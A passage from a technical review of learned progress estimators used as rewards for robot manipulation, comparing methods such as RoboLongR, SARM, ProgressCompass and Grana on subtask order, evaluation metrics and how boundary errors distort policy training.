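A robot can also start a later subtask without finishing an earlier one. In the drawer task, suppose the robot opens the drawer, fails to pick up the block and closes the drawer. The last image shows a shut drawer, as it would after a success, and if the block has rolled out of the camera's view, the failure and success images may be identical. The correct score is 0, because the robot has to repeat everything, but an estimator that judges by appearance would output a score near 1. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) uses this empty drawer as its main example of how a learned reward can teach a robot to skip steps.

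A robot can sometimes omit a subtask correctly. In the parcel recordings that Wang and colleagues collected, some parcels are already centred or have the label facing up, so the robot doesn't need to move or flip them. The progress labels count these subtasks as complete from the start, so such a recording begins with progress above 0. An estimator therefore has to distinguish a subtask that the robot wrongly skipped from one that was unnecessary.

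### The same image after different histories

Suppose two equally common moments look the same but should have the scores p and q. An estimator that sees only the current image gives both the same score v, and

|v − p| + |v − q| ≥ |p − q|

so its average error is at least half the gap between p and q. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, show that this limit holds for any such estimator, however large the network. For the shut drawer, with the block either inside or lost from view, the gap is 1 and the average error is at least 0.5. For a half-open drawer, which should score 1/6 during opening and 5/6 during closing, it is at least 1/3, a whole subtask.

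Access to earlier frames helps only if they include the right moment. If an estimator reads B random frames from a recording of length t, it misses an event of length L with probability

(1 − L/t)^B

If the release of the block into the drawer is visible for 2 seconds of a 30-second video, eight random frames will all miss it 58% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues selected 120 recordings of 24 tasks in which progress depends on history to test existing estimators. Five estimators, including Robometer and TOPReward, had mean absolute errors between 0.156 and 0.310. Even those that read the whole history made large errors. In one example, the robot had to insert three tubes in a fixed order, and estimated progress was already 0.78 after the first tube. In another, the robot pressed the same button eight times, and estimated progress was about the same after every press.

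Zhang and colleagues then gave each estimator the current subtask's description and only that subtask's part of the video, and placed the resulting estimate at the correct position on the progress scale. The errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 0.034 and 0.067. They conclude that the estimators work reliably once they have the right context.

That conclusion is too favorable to the estimators. The recordings contain 4.6 subtasks on average. If each subtask counts as an equal share of the task, knowing the current subtask and always guessing that it is half done would give a mean error of about 0.054. TOPReward's error of 0.067 is worse than that, and Robometer's 0.049 is only slightly better. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the annotated position. When each subtask started from the estimator's own last score instead of the true position, the errors fell by only 7% to 70%,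 depending on the estimator.

### Training on swapped segments

Successful demonstrations do not show a robot closing an empty drawer. Chen and colleagues therefore create recordings in the wrong order. They cut a demonstration into segments and, half the time, swap two neighbouring ones, so that opening, placing and closing become opening, closing and placing. The labels stay the same up to the first displaced step t\* and are 0 from then on:

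label = y(t) if t < t\*, and 0 if t ≥ t\*

In the first round of training, y(t) is (t/T)². This is still an elapsed-time label, but it rises slowly at first and faster later. For a 30-second drawer demonstration, the labels are:

| Time | Original recording | Label | Swapped recording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | drawer shut | 0 | drawer shut | 0 |
| just before 10 s | drawer open | 0.11 | drawer open | 0.11 |
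| 15 s | block on its way | 0.25 | drawer half shut | 0 |
| just before 20 s | block in drawer | 0.44 | drawer shut | 0 |
| 30 s | drawer shut, block inside | 1 | drawer open, block inside | 0 |

The zeros are right for a robot that closes an empty drawer, but too low if it then reopens the drawer and puts the block in. The label stays at 0 even though two of the three subtasks are complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can penalize recoveries.

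A swapped recording also differs from a real attempt that skips a subtask. Its closing segment comes from a successful demonstration, so the block is already inside the drawer. The block vanishes from the table at the first cut, then reappears at the second, when the drawer is suddenly open. A network could learn to detect these impossible changes instead of the missing step. Chen and colleagues list these visible cuts as a limitation of their method. A real robot's attempts contain no cuts, so a network that relied on them would fail to detect a skipped subtask.

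The network needs to retain evidence that is no longer visible. RoboLongR's main network processes up to 100 frames at once, and a recurrent memory, which the network updates as it goes, summarizes earlier frames. The estimator uses no future frames, so it can score a robot that is still moving.

In the second round of training, Chen and colleagues choose new cuts by smoothing the score curve from the first round and using its second derivative to find where it bends most sharply. The label curve (t/T)² has no sharp bends, so these are places where the network's scores depart from its labels. Chen and colleagues note that they may not be subtask boundaries. The method found suitable bends in 91% of cases for opening and closing tasks but in only 52% for tasks that combine several steps. When it finds none, it cuts the recording into five equal parts, which can split a subtask in the middle.

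### Telling correct and swapped orders apart

Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on 180 correct demonstrations held out from training, ten from each of 18 simulated tasks. They made three altered versions of each and compared the average scores. They ran the same test on ReWiND, which is trained on demonstrations played partly backward but not on reordered ones.

| Measure | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
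|---|---|---|
| average score, correct minus swapped | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| average score, correct minus rewound | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| average score, correct minus spliced | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| pairs in which the correct order scores higher than the swapped one | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| mean squared error on correct demonstrations | 0.021 | 0.023 |

ReWiND ranked 99 of the 180 swapped pairs correctly, close to the 90 expected by chance, while RoboLongR ranked 162 correctly. ReWiND scored the rewound recordings much lower than the correct ones, so a general inability to recognize bad recordings does not explain its result on the swapped pairs.

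A spliced recording replaces one segment with the same subtask from another successful demonstration, so it contains cuts but keeps the correct order. RoboLongR hardly lowered its score for these recordings, so it does not penalize every cut. It could still be detecting impossible changes between scenes, because the splices join scenes that match, with the drawer and the block where they should be. RoboLongR had also trained on splices with normal labels, so it had learned to score them normally.

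The similar errors on correct demonstrations suggest that RoboLongR did not become sensitive to order by getting worse at estimating ordinary progress. However, the comparison favours RoboLongR because the reference curve is (t/T)², its own first-round label. A model that perfectly predicted ReWiND's usual label, t/T, would still have an error of 0.033 on this measure. Neither model is very accurate, since both typically miss by about 0.15, almost half a subtask in a three-step task.

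Some of the successes in the 90% figure may also be errors. Nine of the 18 tasks, such as putting books on a shelf, allow a flexible order, and they supply 90 of the pairs. RoboLongR misranked only 18 pairs in total, so it must have scored the swapped version lower in at least 72 of those 90. Some of these swaps may be physically impossible, for example if the robot releases a book before grasping it. But if a swap only changes which book comes first, the swapped version should not score lower. Chen and colleagues warn that their training can penalize valid alternative orders.

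### Penalizing a falling stage index

Another approach is to train an estimator to predict the stage number and penalize it whenever the number falls. Chen and colleagues built such a baseline on RoboLongR's network. With ẑ for the predicted stage number, averaged over the stage probabilities, the penalty is the mean over the recording of

max(0, ẑ(t − 1) − ẑ(t))

Penalizing the network for lowering its predicted stage number doesn't discourage skipping. If the robot opens the drawer and closes it without the block, the number rises from 1 to 3 and the penalty is zero. If the robot then goes back for the block, the number should fall to 2, but the penalty discourages that decrease. The same happens when a robot drops an object and has to return to an earlier stage.

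Policies trained with this baseline succeeded in 20.1% of trials, compared with 24.3% for RoboLongR without swapped segments. The penalty may not be the only reason for the gap, since the baseline's training objective also omits the rewound recordings that RoboLongR uses.

### Success of the trained policies

None of the 18 test tasks appeared in the reward model's training data. Each policy trained first by imitation on 20 demonstrations of its task, then by reinforcement learning for 200,000 simulation steps. The reward at each step was the score itself rather than the change in progress, so the robot could also accumulate reward by staying at a high score. The table shows average success over 150 trials per task.

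| Reward during practice | Success |
|---|---|
| no practice, imitation only | 7.8% |
| success or failure at the end | 6.8% |
| LIV | 2.9% |
| stage prediction with penalty | 20.1% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR without swapped segments | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR without correction after failures | 28.4% |
| RoboLongR without recurrent memory | 28.9% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |

Swapping made the largest difference of these three components. Removing it cut RoboLongR's 9.2-point lead over ReWiND by 7.5 percentage points. The recurrent memory added only 2.9 points, perhaps because the 100 frames given to the main network already cover much of the relevant history.

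RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was larger on tasks where order matters. On the nine tasks with strong physical prerequisites, such as putting an item in a drawer, the success rate was 37.8% with RoboLongR and 23.6% with ReWiND. On the nine tasks with a flexible order, it was 25.9% and 21.6%. This is consistent with swapping teaching the estimator about prerequisites. But the two groups also require different manipulation skills, and the published ablation averages over all 18 tasks, so it doesn't show whether swapping caused the difference.

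Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ReWiND on a real robot arm, with ten trials per method on each of four tasks. A judge who did not know which method was running counted 23 successes in 40 trials for RoboLongR and 10 in 40 for ReWiND. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2. The 95% intervals for the overall success rates do not overlap (42% to 72% for RoboLongR, 14% to 40% for ReWiND), but ten trials are too few for firm conclusions about a single task. The trials compare complete methods, and only RoboLongR includes correction after failures.

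ReWiND gave substantial scores to real attempts in which the robot had missed a prerequisite, while RoboLongR separated these failures more clearly from valid attempts. In a failed attempt to wipe a board, RoboLongR's score rose near the end as the scene came to resemble a clean board, but it stayed below the score for a valid attempt. These recordings contain no artificial cuts, so they are better evidence that RoboLongR responds to missing steps than the swapped pairs are. However, they are only a few illustrated examples.

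### Correction after high-scoring failures

As a policy practises, it will produce behaviour that is absent from the reward model's training data. RoboLongR therefore flags any failed attempt whose score exceeded 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, a single training step pushes every score in the three recordings toward 0.

A failure at the end of an attempt doesn't show which part went wrong. If the score follows (t/T)² in the 30-second drawer task, it passes 0.65 after about 24 seconds, when the block is inside and the drawer is about 40% shut. If the robot then loses its grip on the handle and never finishes, the high score was still correct, but three such failures would also lower the scores for opening the drawer and placing the block. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correcting whole recordings can suppress real partial progress and make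 the reward drift. The correction step includes no successful demonstrations that could counteract this.

### Keeping a record of completed subtasks

A system can store past events explicitly rather than rely on a network to learn which ones to remember. The simplest record is the previous score. Wang and colleagues train their estimator to assign a probability to each of 201 progress values. For a half-open drawer, the probabilities might peak at both 1/6 and 5/6, and the estimator picks the peak closer to its last score. On a bottle-scanning task, this rule had a mean error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for taking the median. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the median did slightly better. If the estimator settles on the wrong peak, it may stay there.

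*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed record called a reward machine, a diagram whose states represent what the robot has completed, with conditions for moving from one state to the next. A language model writes the diagram from the task description, and a vision-language model checks the conditions in individual images, such as whether the drawer is open. The diagram can allow several routes to the goal, so a robot told to open a drawer and a window gets credit for opening them in either order. RoboLongR's zero labels could penalize one of those orders.

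The vision-language model sometimes makes mistakes, so Parac and colleagues keep a probability for every state instead of choosing one. The diagram also includes physical preconditions. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report that it is open cannot change its estimated state from "locked" to "open".

Here is an example with invented numbers for an unlocked drawer. Suppose it has a 2% chance of opening at each step, and the model reports "open" for 90% of open drawers and 5% of shut ones. After a single report, the probability that the drawer is open is

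(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

A second report in a row raises the probability to 0.88, assuming the drawer stays open once opened. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but a misleading shadow could easily cause the same mistake in several consecutive images.

A record of completed steps can improve progress estimates. Parac and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle. GVL scores shuffled frames, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they used the vision-language model to find when the agent reached the triangle, then ran GVL separately on the frames before and after that point.

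They then trained policies for a simulated robot arm. The policy for putting a cube in a drawer succeeded 87% of the time with their reward, 6% with GVL's and 4% with imitation alone. For opening both a drawer and a window, success was 98% with the state probabilities and preconditions but 59% when the system treated every report as correct. Closing and locking both was harder, and success was 53%, compared with 97% when the reports were perfect. The vision-language model was least reliable at recognizing a closed drawer or window, and the empty-drawer problem also requires recognizing a closed drawer.

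These policies used diagrams written by experts, although the language model produced an equivalent diagram in 114 of 120 attempts. The method also needs some labeled recordings to measure how often each type of report is wrong.

ProgressCompass adds a similar record to an existing estimator without retraining it. One vision-language model writes a plan and describes the change that should be visible when the current subtask is complete. Robometer scores the frames since that subtask began. Another vision-language model then compares frames from before, during and after the subtask to decide whether to accept it as complete. This reduced Robometer's mean error from 0.254 to 0.093 on the 120 recordings. Without the description of the expected change, the error was 0.183.

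Zhang and colleagues also cut some recordings short while keeping the full instruction, so that the robot appeared to leave out the last steps. Scores were off by an average of 0.327 for Robometer alone and 0.073 for ProgressCompass. The test did not cover steps skipped in the middle of a task.

If a robot closed an empty drawer, ProgressCompass should stay on the block subtask and keep the score near 1/3. This is much better than a score near 1, but still too high, because the drawer is shut again and the robot has to start over. ProgressCompass cannot lower the score to 0 because it never reopens a subtask it has accepted as complete.

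## How much resolution subtask-aware estimators restore

If an estimator always identified the right subtask but always guessed that it was half done, its progress curve would be a staircase. Its RMSE would be 1/√12, or about 0.29 subtask units, if progress within each subtask rises evenly. A published estimator with a larger RMSE is less accurate, on average, than this baseline, which uses only the identity of the current subtask. All the comparisons in this section come from teams testing their own models.

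### Reported improvements

Chen and colleagues trained SARM on 90% of their 700 annotated shirt-folding recordings and tested it on the other 70. For dish unloading, they tested it on 30 held-out recordings. The trainable baselines used the same recordings and networks of similar size. The table shows mean squared errors on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Estimator | Identifies the subtask | T-shirt | Dishes |
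|---|---|---|---|
| VICtoR | yes | 0.079 | – |
| GVL | no | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| REDS | yes | 0.036 | – |
| LIV | no | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| ReWiND | no | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| SARM | yes | 0.009 | 0.013 |

SARM has the lowest error on both tasks, but identifying the subtask does not guarantee a low error. VICtoR and REDS also identify the subtask, and both are less accurate than ReWiND on the T-shirt task.

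Squaring the errors also makes the gaps look larger. After taking square roots, the typical error on T-shirts is 0.095 for SARM and 0.138 for ReWiND, a 31% reduction, compared with 53% for the squared errors. On dishes, the reduction after taking square roots is 15%. In the five-subtask shirt protocol, an error of 0.095 is almost twice the share of the progress scale assigned to grabbing the shirt, but about a sixth of the share assigned to folding it.

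With unequal shares, the staircase has a mean squared error of

(sum of share³) / 12

because a subtask with share s takes up a fraction s of the frames and spans s of the scale. For the five-subtask protocol this is 0.015. SARM is therefore more accurate than a perfect selector with no sense of local progress, and ReWiND is less accurate.

Part of SARM's lead may come from the test. It measures error against SARM's own training labels, whereas ReWiND normally learns to predict elapsed time, so ReWiND would show some error even if it predicted its own labels perfectly. SARM's settings also matter about as much as the choice of estimator. When Chen and colleagues spaced SARM's input images two seconds apart instead of one, its error on T-shirts rose from 0.009 to 0.022, which is worse than ReWiND's. They report varying the spacing only for SARM.

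Chen and colleagues tested SARM2 on ten held-out recordings from each of ten tasks. Five of the tasks are classic, such as folding clothes and moving plates, and five are unconventional, such as sweeping with a broom or putting away an umbrella. The last column shows how much lower SARM2's error is over all ten tasks.

| Estimator | Classic | Unconventional | All ten | SARM2's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
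| TOPReward | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 81% |
| Robometer, as released | 0.067 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 78% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 53% |
| ReWiND | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 44% |
| SARM2 without selector | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 41% |
| SARM2 with a single gate | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 23% |
| SARM2 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.020 | – |

SARM2 reduces error by 44% relative to ReWiND, the most accurate baseline, which Chen and colleagues trained from scratch on the same ten tasks. The reduction is 77% on the classic tasks and 30% on the unconventional ones, where SARM2's typical error is still 0.18, almost a fifth of the whole task. The 80% reduction "over the strongest baselines" reported in the abstract applies only to TOPReward and the released Robometer, neither of which was trained on these tasks.

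Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate reference curve for this test, so the reference is presumably the remaining-time label that SARM2 learns. ReWiND's elapsed-time label differs from it only by a constant, so this comparison is fairer than the one with SARM. If so, however, a low error shows that the model predicts time well, not that an open drawer gets the same score in every recording. For the same reason, SARM2's 0.020 and SARM's 0.009 are not comparable.

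### How much of the gain comes from the selector

In the SARM2 table, the version without a selector is essentially ReWiND with a set of experts and one gate, and the experts alone lower the error only from 0.036 to 0.034. Feeding the predicted action primitive to the network lowers it to 0.026, and using the primitive to choose the gate lowers it to 0.020. By this rough breakdown, the selector accounts for 0.014 of the 0.016 reduction in error.

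Most of this gain comes from the classic tasks, where adding the primitive as an input cuts the error from 0.025 to 0.010. On the unconventional tasks, the error falls only from 0.040 to 0.038.

The selector's benefit also depends on the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues built a version with the same selector and eight gates, but put the experts inside the transformer instead of the output head. Its error was 0.033, about the same as with no selector. Activating four experts at a time instead of two gave 0.029. No result includes a measure of variation between training runs, so small differences between versions mean little.

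Wang and colleagues retrained SARM on 1,757 parcel-handling recordings and 1,081 bottle-scanning recordings and compared it with their estimator, REMORA. Both models learned from the same labels, which were built on annotated subtask boundaries and fell in value during mistakes. REMORA has no subtask selector, and its score is either the median of its predicted probabilities or the peak closest to its previous score. The table shows mean absolute errors.

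| Estimator | Parcels | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| REMORA, median | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| REMORA, closest peak | 0.011 | 0.033 |

On parcels, where mistakes are rare, both versions of REMORA beat SARM. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain a mistake, REMORA's median estimate is much worse than SARM's. The median can fall between two plausible subtasks, whereas SARM selects one. Using the closest peak instead of the median avoids this problem and brings REMORA's error slightly below SARM's, without explicitly identifying a subtask.

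This suggests that the important step is settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous scene, and that a subtask selector is one of several ways to do it. Labels tied to subtask boundaries can also help a whole-task estimator. The comparison between REMORA and SARM isn't fully even, because REMORA builds on a large pretrained robot policy, while the published version of SARM has only 60 million parameters.

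### How much data a selector needs

Cao and colleagues compared Grana with SARM, SARM2 and Robometer on five assembly tasks. They trained each model on 15 labeled recordings per task, using Grana's reference curves as the target, and tested it on 24 to 30 others. They also ran GPT-6 with subtask composition but no training. Numbers in brackets are the maximum number of subtasks, and errors are RMSE in subtask units.

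| Estimator | Circuit (3) | Fire truck (9) | Airplane (9) | Red car (10) | Pupgo car (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.186 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.658 | 0.319 |
| SARM | 0.361 | 0.541 | 0.747 | 1.124 | 0.404 |
| SARM2 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.498 | 0.629 | 0.389 |
| Grana | 0.156 | 0.226 | 0.308 | 0.394 | 0.256 |
| GPT-6, composed | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.451 | 0.524 | 1.814 |

Robometer, which has no selector, beats SARM on all five tasks and SARM2 on three. Grana has the lowest error on every task, so estimators with a selector are not consistently better or worse than those without one. Few estimators meet the staircase standard of 0.29. Grana meets it on three tasks and Robometer on one, while SARM is off by more than one subtask on the red car.

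On two of the tasks, Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 recordings. For the airplane, they also trained the base Qwen model to predict whole-task progress directly.

| Estimator | Airplane, 15 | Red car, 15 | Airplane, 100 | Red car, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.493 | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.549 |
| SARM | 0.747 | 1.124 | 0.485 | 0.539 |
| SARM2 | 0.498 | 0.629 | 0.461 | 0.472 |
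| Base Qwen, whole task | 0.462 | – | 0.359 | – |
| Grana without pretraining | 0.382 | 0.502 | 0.311 | 0.445 |
| Grana | 0.308 | 0.394 | 0.262 | 0.319 |

SARM improves the most with the extra data. Its error falls by 35% on the airplane and 52% on the car, which brings it level with Robometer, whose error falls by only 1% and 17%.

The likely reason is that SARM has to learn its subtask classifier from the target task alone. With 15 recordings, it has only 15 examples of each hand-off, and a misclassification can move the score by a whole subtask or more. Chen and colleagues had hundreds of recordings for their own work on T-shirts. When they trained SARM on only the smaller set of 200 recordings, its error on recordings from the larger set was 0.027, three times that of the full model. The two sets also use different annotation protocols, which may explain part of the difference.

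However, Robometer had the advantage of earlier training on more than a million robot recordings. Grana without pretraining is a better guide to what a selector needs, because it had no earlier training on progress. Its airplane error with 15 recordings (0.382) is still lower than SARM's with 100 (0.485). Its selector is a vision-language model that takes the subtask descriptions as input, and with 15 recordings it chose correctly 93% of the time on the red car. A selector can therefore work with few recordings if it can already interpret the descriptions, but a classifier trained from scratch seems to need far more.

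Base Qwen, which predicts progress directly with no selector and no pretraining on progress, beats Robometer, SARM and SARM2 on the airplane at both data sizes. Adding subtask composition lowers its error by 0.080 with 15 recordings and 0.048 with 100. Pretraining on progress then lowers it by another 0.074 and 0.049, so the two contribute about equally. The underlying network and its inputs may matter more than either. Grana's input can include images from after the moment being scored, while SARM's covers only the preceding eight seconds. The later images are particularly useful at a hand-off between subtasks.

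Reusing a classifier-based estimator is also difficult. Cao and colleagues had to fit a new classifier for each task, though they reused the rest of a pretrained SARM. The airplane error was 24% higher than that of SARM without pretraining when they used 15 recordings, and 29% lower when they used 100. A bottleneck in the new classifier could explain this pattern, but such large swings could also reflect unstable training.

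The two SARM models had even more trouble when the robot changed. Cao and colleagues took estimators that had learned airplane assembly on one robot and adapted them to another with ten recordings. On 30 test recordings, the errors were 0.452 for Grana, 0.556 for Robometer, 0.919 for SARM and 1.167 for SARM2. Both SARM models use the robot's joint positions as well as the images, so a new robot changes more of their input.

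### What rank correlation misses

Many evaluations use value-order correlation, which Ma and colleagues introduced with GVL. It takes the scores v₁ to v_T for the frames of an expert recording, sorts the frames by score, and checks how well that order matches the order in time:

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T))

Here argsort lists the frame numbers from the lowest score to the highest. A value of 1 means each frame scores higher than the one before it, and −1 means the order is reversed. The measure needs no progress labels, only a recording in which the task advances steadily.

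The measure uses only the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by any jump that keeps the order, such as the one when the gripper let go of the drawer handle. It does penalize a perfectly flat plateau, since tied scores have no order, but even the slightest upward slope avoids the penalty.

A short jump barely lowers the correlation, even if it breaks the order of the frames. For example, a recording of 1,000 frames with a perfectly straight curve has a correlation of 1. Raising ten frames near a boundary by 1/9, a whole subtask in the airplane task, moves each of them up just over 100 places and moves about 100 others down by up to ten. The correlation falls to 0.9993.

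In one test, Zhang and colleagues supplied the current subtask but started each subtask from the estimator's own last score. ProgressLM's rank correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.99, but its mean absolute error fell only slightly, from 0.180 to 0.167. Its scores were in nearly the right order but still off by about three quarters of a subtask on average, given an average of 4.6 subtasks per recording.

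Ordinary value-order correlation also penalizes an estimator for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the order of the scores with the order of their reference curve, which falls during annotated errors. This removes the penalty, but the measure is still insensitive to jumps. On the bottle task, SARM has a better rank correlation than REMORA (0.978 against 0.959) but a slightly larger mean error. Other measures based on order, such as RoboLongR's ranking of correct and swapped recordings, are also insensitive to jumps.

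### What an average over the recording hides

Mean squared error does register the size of a jump, but it spreads the jump over the whole recording. In the same example, where ten of 1,000 frames are off by 1/9, the jump adds

(10 / 1,000) × (1/9)² = 0.00012

to the mean squared error. SARM's error on T-shirts is 0.009, so a fault of this size would change it to 0.0091, which still rounds to 0.009. The score would nevertheless have been wrong by a full subtask at a moment when a robot might be about to act on it.

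Measuring error in subtask units gives a larger number, but a low error can still hide large mistakes at the boundaries. Grana's lowest error on the airplane task is 0.262, and its square is 0.069. An estimator that was off by a whole subtask in 6.9% of the frames and perfect in the rest would have the same error. In a four-minute recording, it could be off by a whole subtask for two seconds at each of the task's eight boundaries.

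A lower average error also doesn't show that the selector improved estimates at the boundaries, because most frames lie well inside a subtask. When composition lowers the airplane error from 0.462 to 0.382, the improvement might come from sharper transitions between subtasks, better estimates of progress within a subtask, or fewer confusions between distant subtasks.

### Measuring error at the boundary

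Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring jumps with their curvature error. For each frame they compute the second difference of the score,

y(t + 1) − 2y(t) + y(t − 1)

and average how far it is from the second difference of the reference. It is zero on a straight line and large where the score changes speed abruptly. SARM's curvature error is about three times REMORA's on both tasks, at 0.0129 against 0.0042 for parcels and 0.0166 against 0.0057 for bottles.

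Most of SARM's 0.0166 must come from something other than its switches from one subtask to the next. A jump of size h produces a second difference of +h followed by one of −h, so it adds 2h to the total. An average bottle recording has about 580 annotated frames. If the score rose from 0 to 1 entirely in jumps and Wang and colleagues evaluated every annotated frame, the average would be only 2/580, or about 0.003. A frame-to-frame wobble of 0.004 above and below the true curve would be enough to produce SARM's value, and it would be hard to see on a plot. The measure therefore mostly detects flicker, whether from noise in local progress or from a selector switching back and forth.

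Zhang and colleagues compare their ProgressCompass system's score at the end of each annotated subtask with the correct value, which is k/K after k of K subtasks. The mean error is 0.086, or about 0.4 of a subtask. It doubles to 0.172 when the component that checks for completion doesn't receive a description of the expected change.

These errors are almost the same as the averages over all frames, 0.093 and 0.175, so by this measure ProgressCompass is about as accurate at the end of a subtask as elsewhere. But a single value at the end of a subtask doesn't show whether the score stays accurate over the next second. The score could be exactly right when the drawer is open and then jump as soon as the gripper leaves the handle.

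Another approach is to measure timing. Zhang and colleagues report that ProgressCompass reduces Robometer's boundary error by two thirds and roughly triples the share of boundaries it matches to within 5% of the recording's length. Recordings average 4.6 subtasks, so 5% of a recording is almost a quarter of an average subtask, and a match can still be quite late.

*RoboCoach* (2026) switches between robot skills when a progress score crosses a threshold. It uses a stricter time limit, with switch recall defined as the share of human-marked transitions that the system finds within one second. It also reports the average timing error, but only for the transitions it matched, so a system that missed the difficult ones could still have a small average. Both figures depend on when the score crosses the threshold, not on whether it jumped on the way there.

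A limited search found no study that reports the score's error in a window around annotated boundaries, though it would be simple to calculate. In the earlier example, averaging over only the 20 frames around the boundary, ten of which are wrong, gives a mean squared error of 0.0062 instead of 0.00012, which is 50 times as large. Comparing how much the score and the reference curve each rise across the window would distinguish a jump from a constant offset.

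Several teams already have the data for this. SARM and Grana both rely on annotated boundaries, and Wang and colleagues plan to release 3,156 recordings with subtasks and mistakes marked. The window's width would need to be chosen carefully, because annotators may disagree about when a subtask ends. A window of a few frames could measure that disagreement instead of the estimator's error, and a ten-second window would dilute the jump again.

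## What boundary errors do to policy training

Policy training uses the score over short intervals, so a jump in the score that barely changes a recording's average error can still determine how nearby actions affect the policy. The harm depends on how the training method turns scores into weights or rewards.

### Weighted imitation

For SARM, Chen and colleagues developed reward-aligned behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Their version multiplies the loss for each action chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, by a weight that depends on the progress difference d across the chunk:

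- 0 if d < 0
- (d − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, if 0 ≤ d ≤ κ
- 1 if d > κ

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the differences, and κ is a fixed threshold. A chunk with average progress gets a weight of 0.5. Training then divides the weighted loss by the total weight, so when one subtask loses weight, the others gain influence.

We can apply this rule to the drawer curves from the first section. Suppose each chunk lasts one second, μ is 0.033, σ is 0.02 and κ is 0.06. The weights per chunk are then:

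| Time | Action | Ideal | Jump | Plateau | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | opening the drawer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10–11 s | letting go of the handle | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 11–15 s | grasping and lifting the block | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 15–20 s | carrying and placing the block | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 20–21 s | returning to the handle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
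| 21–30 s | closing the drawer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The false jump gives full weight to whatever the operator was doing at that moment. This is harmless if the operator was letting go of the handle cleanly, because the policy should learn to do that anyway. If the operator knocked the block over at the same moment, the policy would imitate the mistake at twice the usual weight. A larger jump wouldn't raise the weight further, because the maximum weight is 1.

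The loss of weight on grasping, carrying and placing is more serious. These nine seconds make up 30% of the total weight with the ideal curve, but only 13% with the jump and 7% with the plateau. The jump reduces their share because the score has already made most of the rise that should happen during them. On a plateau, a flat score gets a weight of 0.5 − μ/4σ, or 0 if that is negative, and any noise that tips the score slightly downward also reduces the weight to 0. The policy would then learn to open and close drawers much better than to put objects in them.

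Chen and colleagues compare scores one chunk apart, so a jump within a single frame raises d for every chunk that spans it. With one-second chunks at 30 frames per second, the jump affects 30 overlapping training examples.

The rule that Cao and colleagues use with Grana compares adjacent frames instead, so a one-frame jump affects the weight of only one action. It also penalizes plateaus less. An operator's action keeps half weight if the score is flat or falls by up to 4% of a subtask per second. In the drawer example, where each subtask takes ten seconds, normal actions also get half weight, so actions on the plateau would lose no weight relative to them. But this tolerance also means the rule doesn't distinguish steady work from idling.

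### Reinforcement learning on progress differences

In reinforcement learning, rewards add up over an episode, which gives errors a chance to cancel. If the reward at each step is the progress difference and there is no discounting, the total is

[P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(T) − P(T − 1)] = P(T) − P(0)

When the reward is the change in progress score, every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so a false jump that later disappears doesn't change the total reward. In the jump curve, the reward for letting go of the handle is 0.23 too high, and the rewards over the next nine seconds are 0.23 too low in total.

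Credit is still misplaced within the episode. Letting go of the handle earns 0.27, almost four times as much as grasping and placing the block. Whether this misleads the policy depends on how much later reward the learning algorithm counts when it evaluates an action. If it counts all the reward that follows, the jump cancels here as well, because all the actions available in a given state start from the same score and the best one is the one that leads to the highest final score.

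In practice, the algorithm relies on a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come. When the progress estimate jumps falsely, the critic's prediction has to fall by exactly as much reward as the jump adds. If it falls by less, the algorithm treats the difference as a real benefit of letting go of the handle.

Discounting also leaves a remainder. If a jump of size h disappears n steps later, its net contribution, measured from the moment of the jump, is

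h − γⁿh = h(1 − γⁿ)

where γ is the discount per step. Cao and colleagues use 0.997. An excess of 0.23 that disappears after 100 steps would then leave a profit of 0.06. A robot could earn this profit repeatedly by gripping and releasing the handle. Using γP(t + 1) − P(t) as the reward removes the profit, because the discounted rewards then cancel exactly except for the first and last scores.

Short errors do less damage. Cao and colleagues add up the differences in estimated progress over chunks of 20 steps. So if the subtask selector switches to the next subtask and back within one chunk, at most about 6% of the resulting jump remains in that chunk's reward.

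The error from a plateau also cancels over the episode, but the policy gets no useful feedback while the plateau lasts. The robot receives no reward for a secure grasp and no penalty for dropping the block until the score catches up at the end of the subtask, so a reward meant to be continuous becomes a single delayed one.

An error in the final score never cancels, so if closing an empty drawer ends with a score near 1, the robot earns nearly the full reward for an attempt that accomplished nothing. The final score can therefore matter more than the boundary scores for an algorithm that looks far ahead. Weighted imitation looks only one chunk ahead, so it is directly exposed to every boundary error.

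### Rewarding the score itself

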